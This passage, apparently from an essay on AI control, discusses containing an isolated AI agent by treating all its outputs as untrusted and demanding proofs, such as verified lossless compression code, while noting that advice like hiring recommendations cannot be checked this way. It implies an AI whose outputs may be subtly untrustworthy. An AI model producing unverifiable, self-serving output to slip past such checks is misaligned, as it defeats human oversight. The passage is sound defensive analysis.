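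People can reduce this risk by treating everything that leaves the compartment as untrusted and asking for evidence where it exists. For instance, a company could let an isolated agent rewrite its compression software and accept the new version only with a proof that decompression always restores the original data. But the company could not demand a similar proof for the agent's advice on whom to hire.
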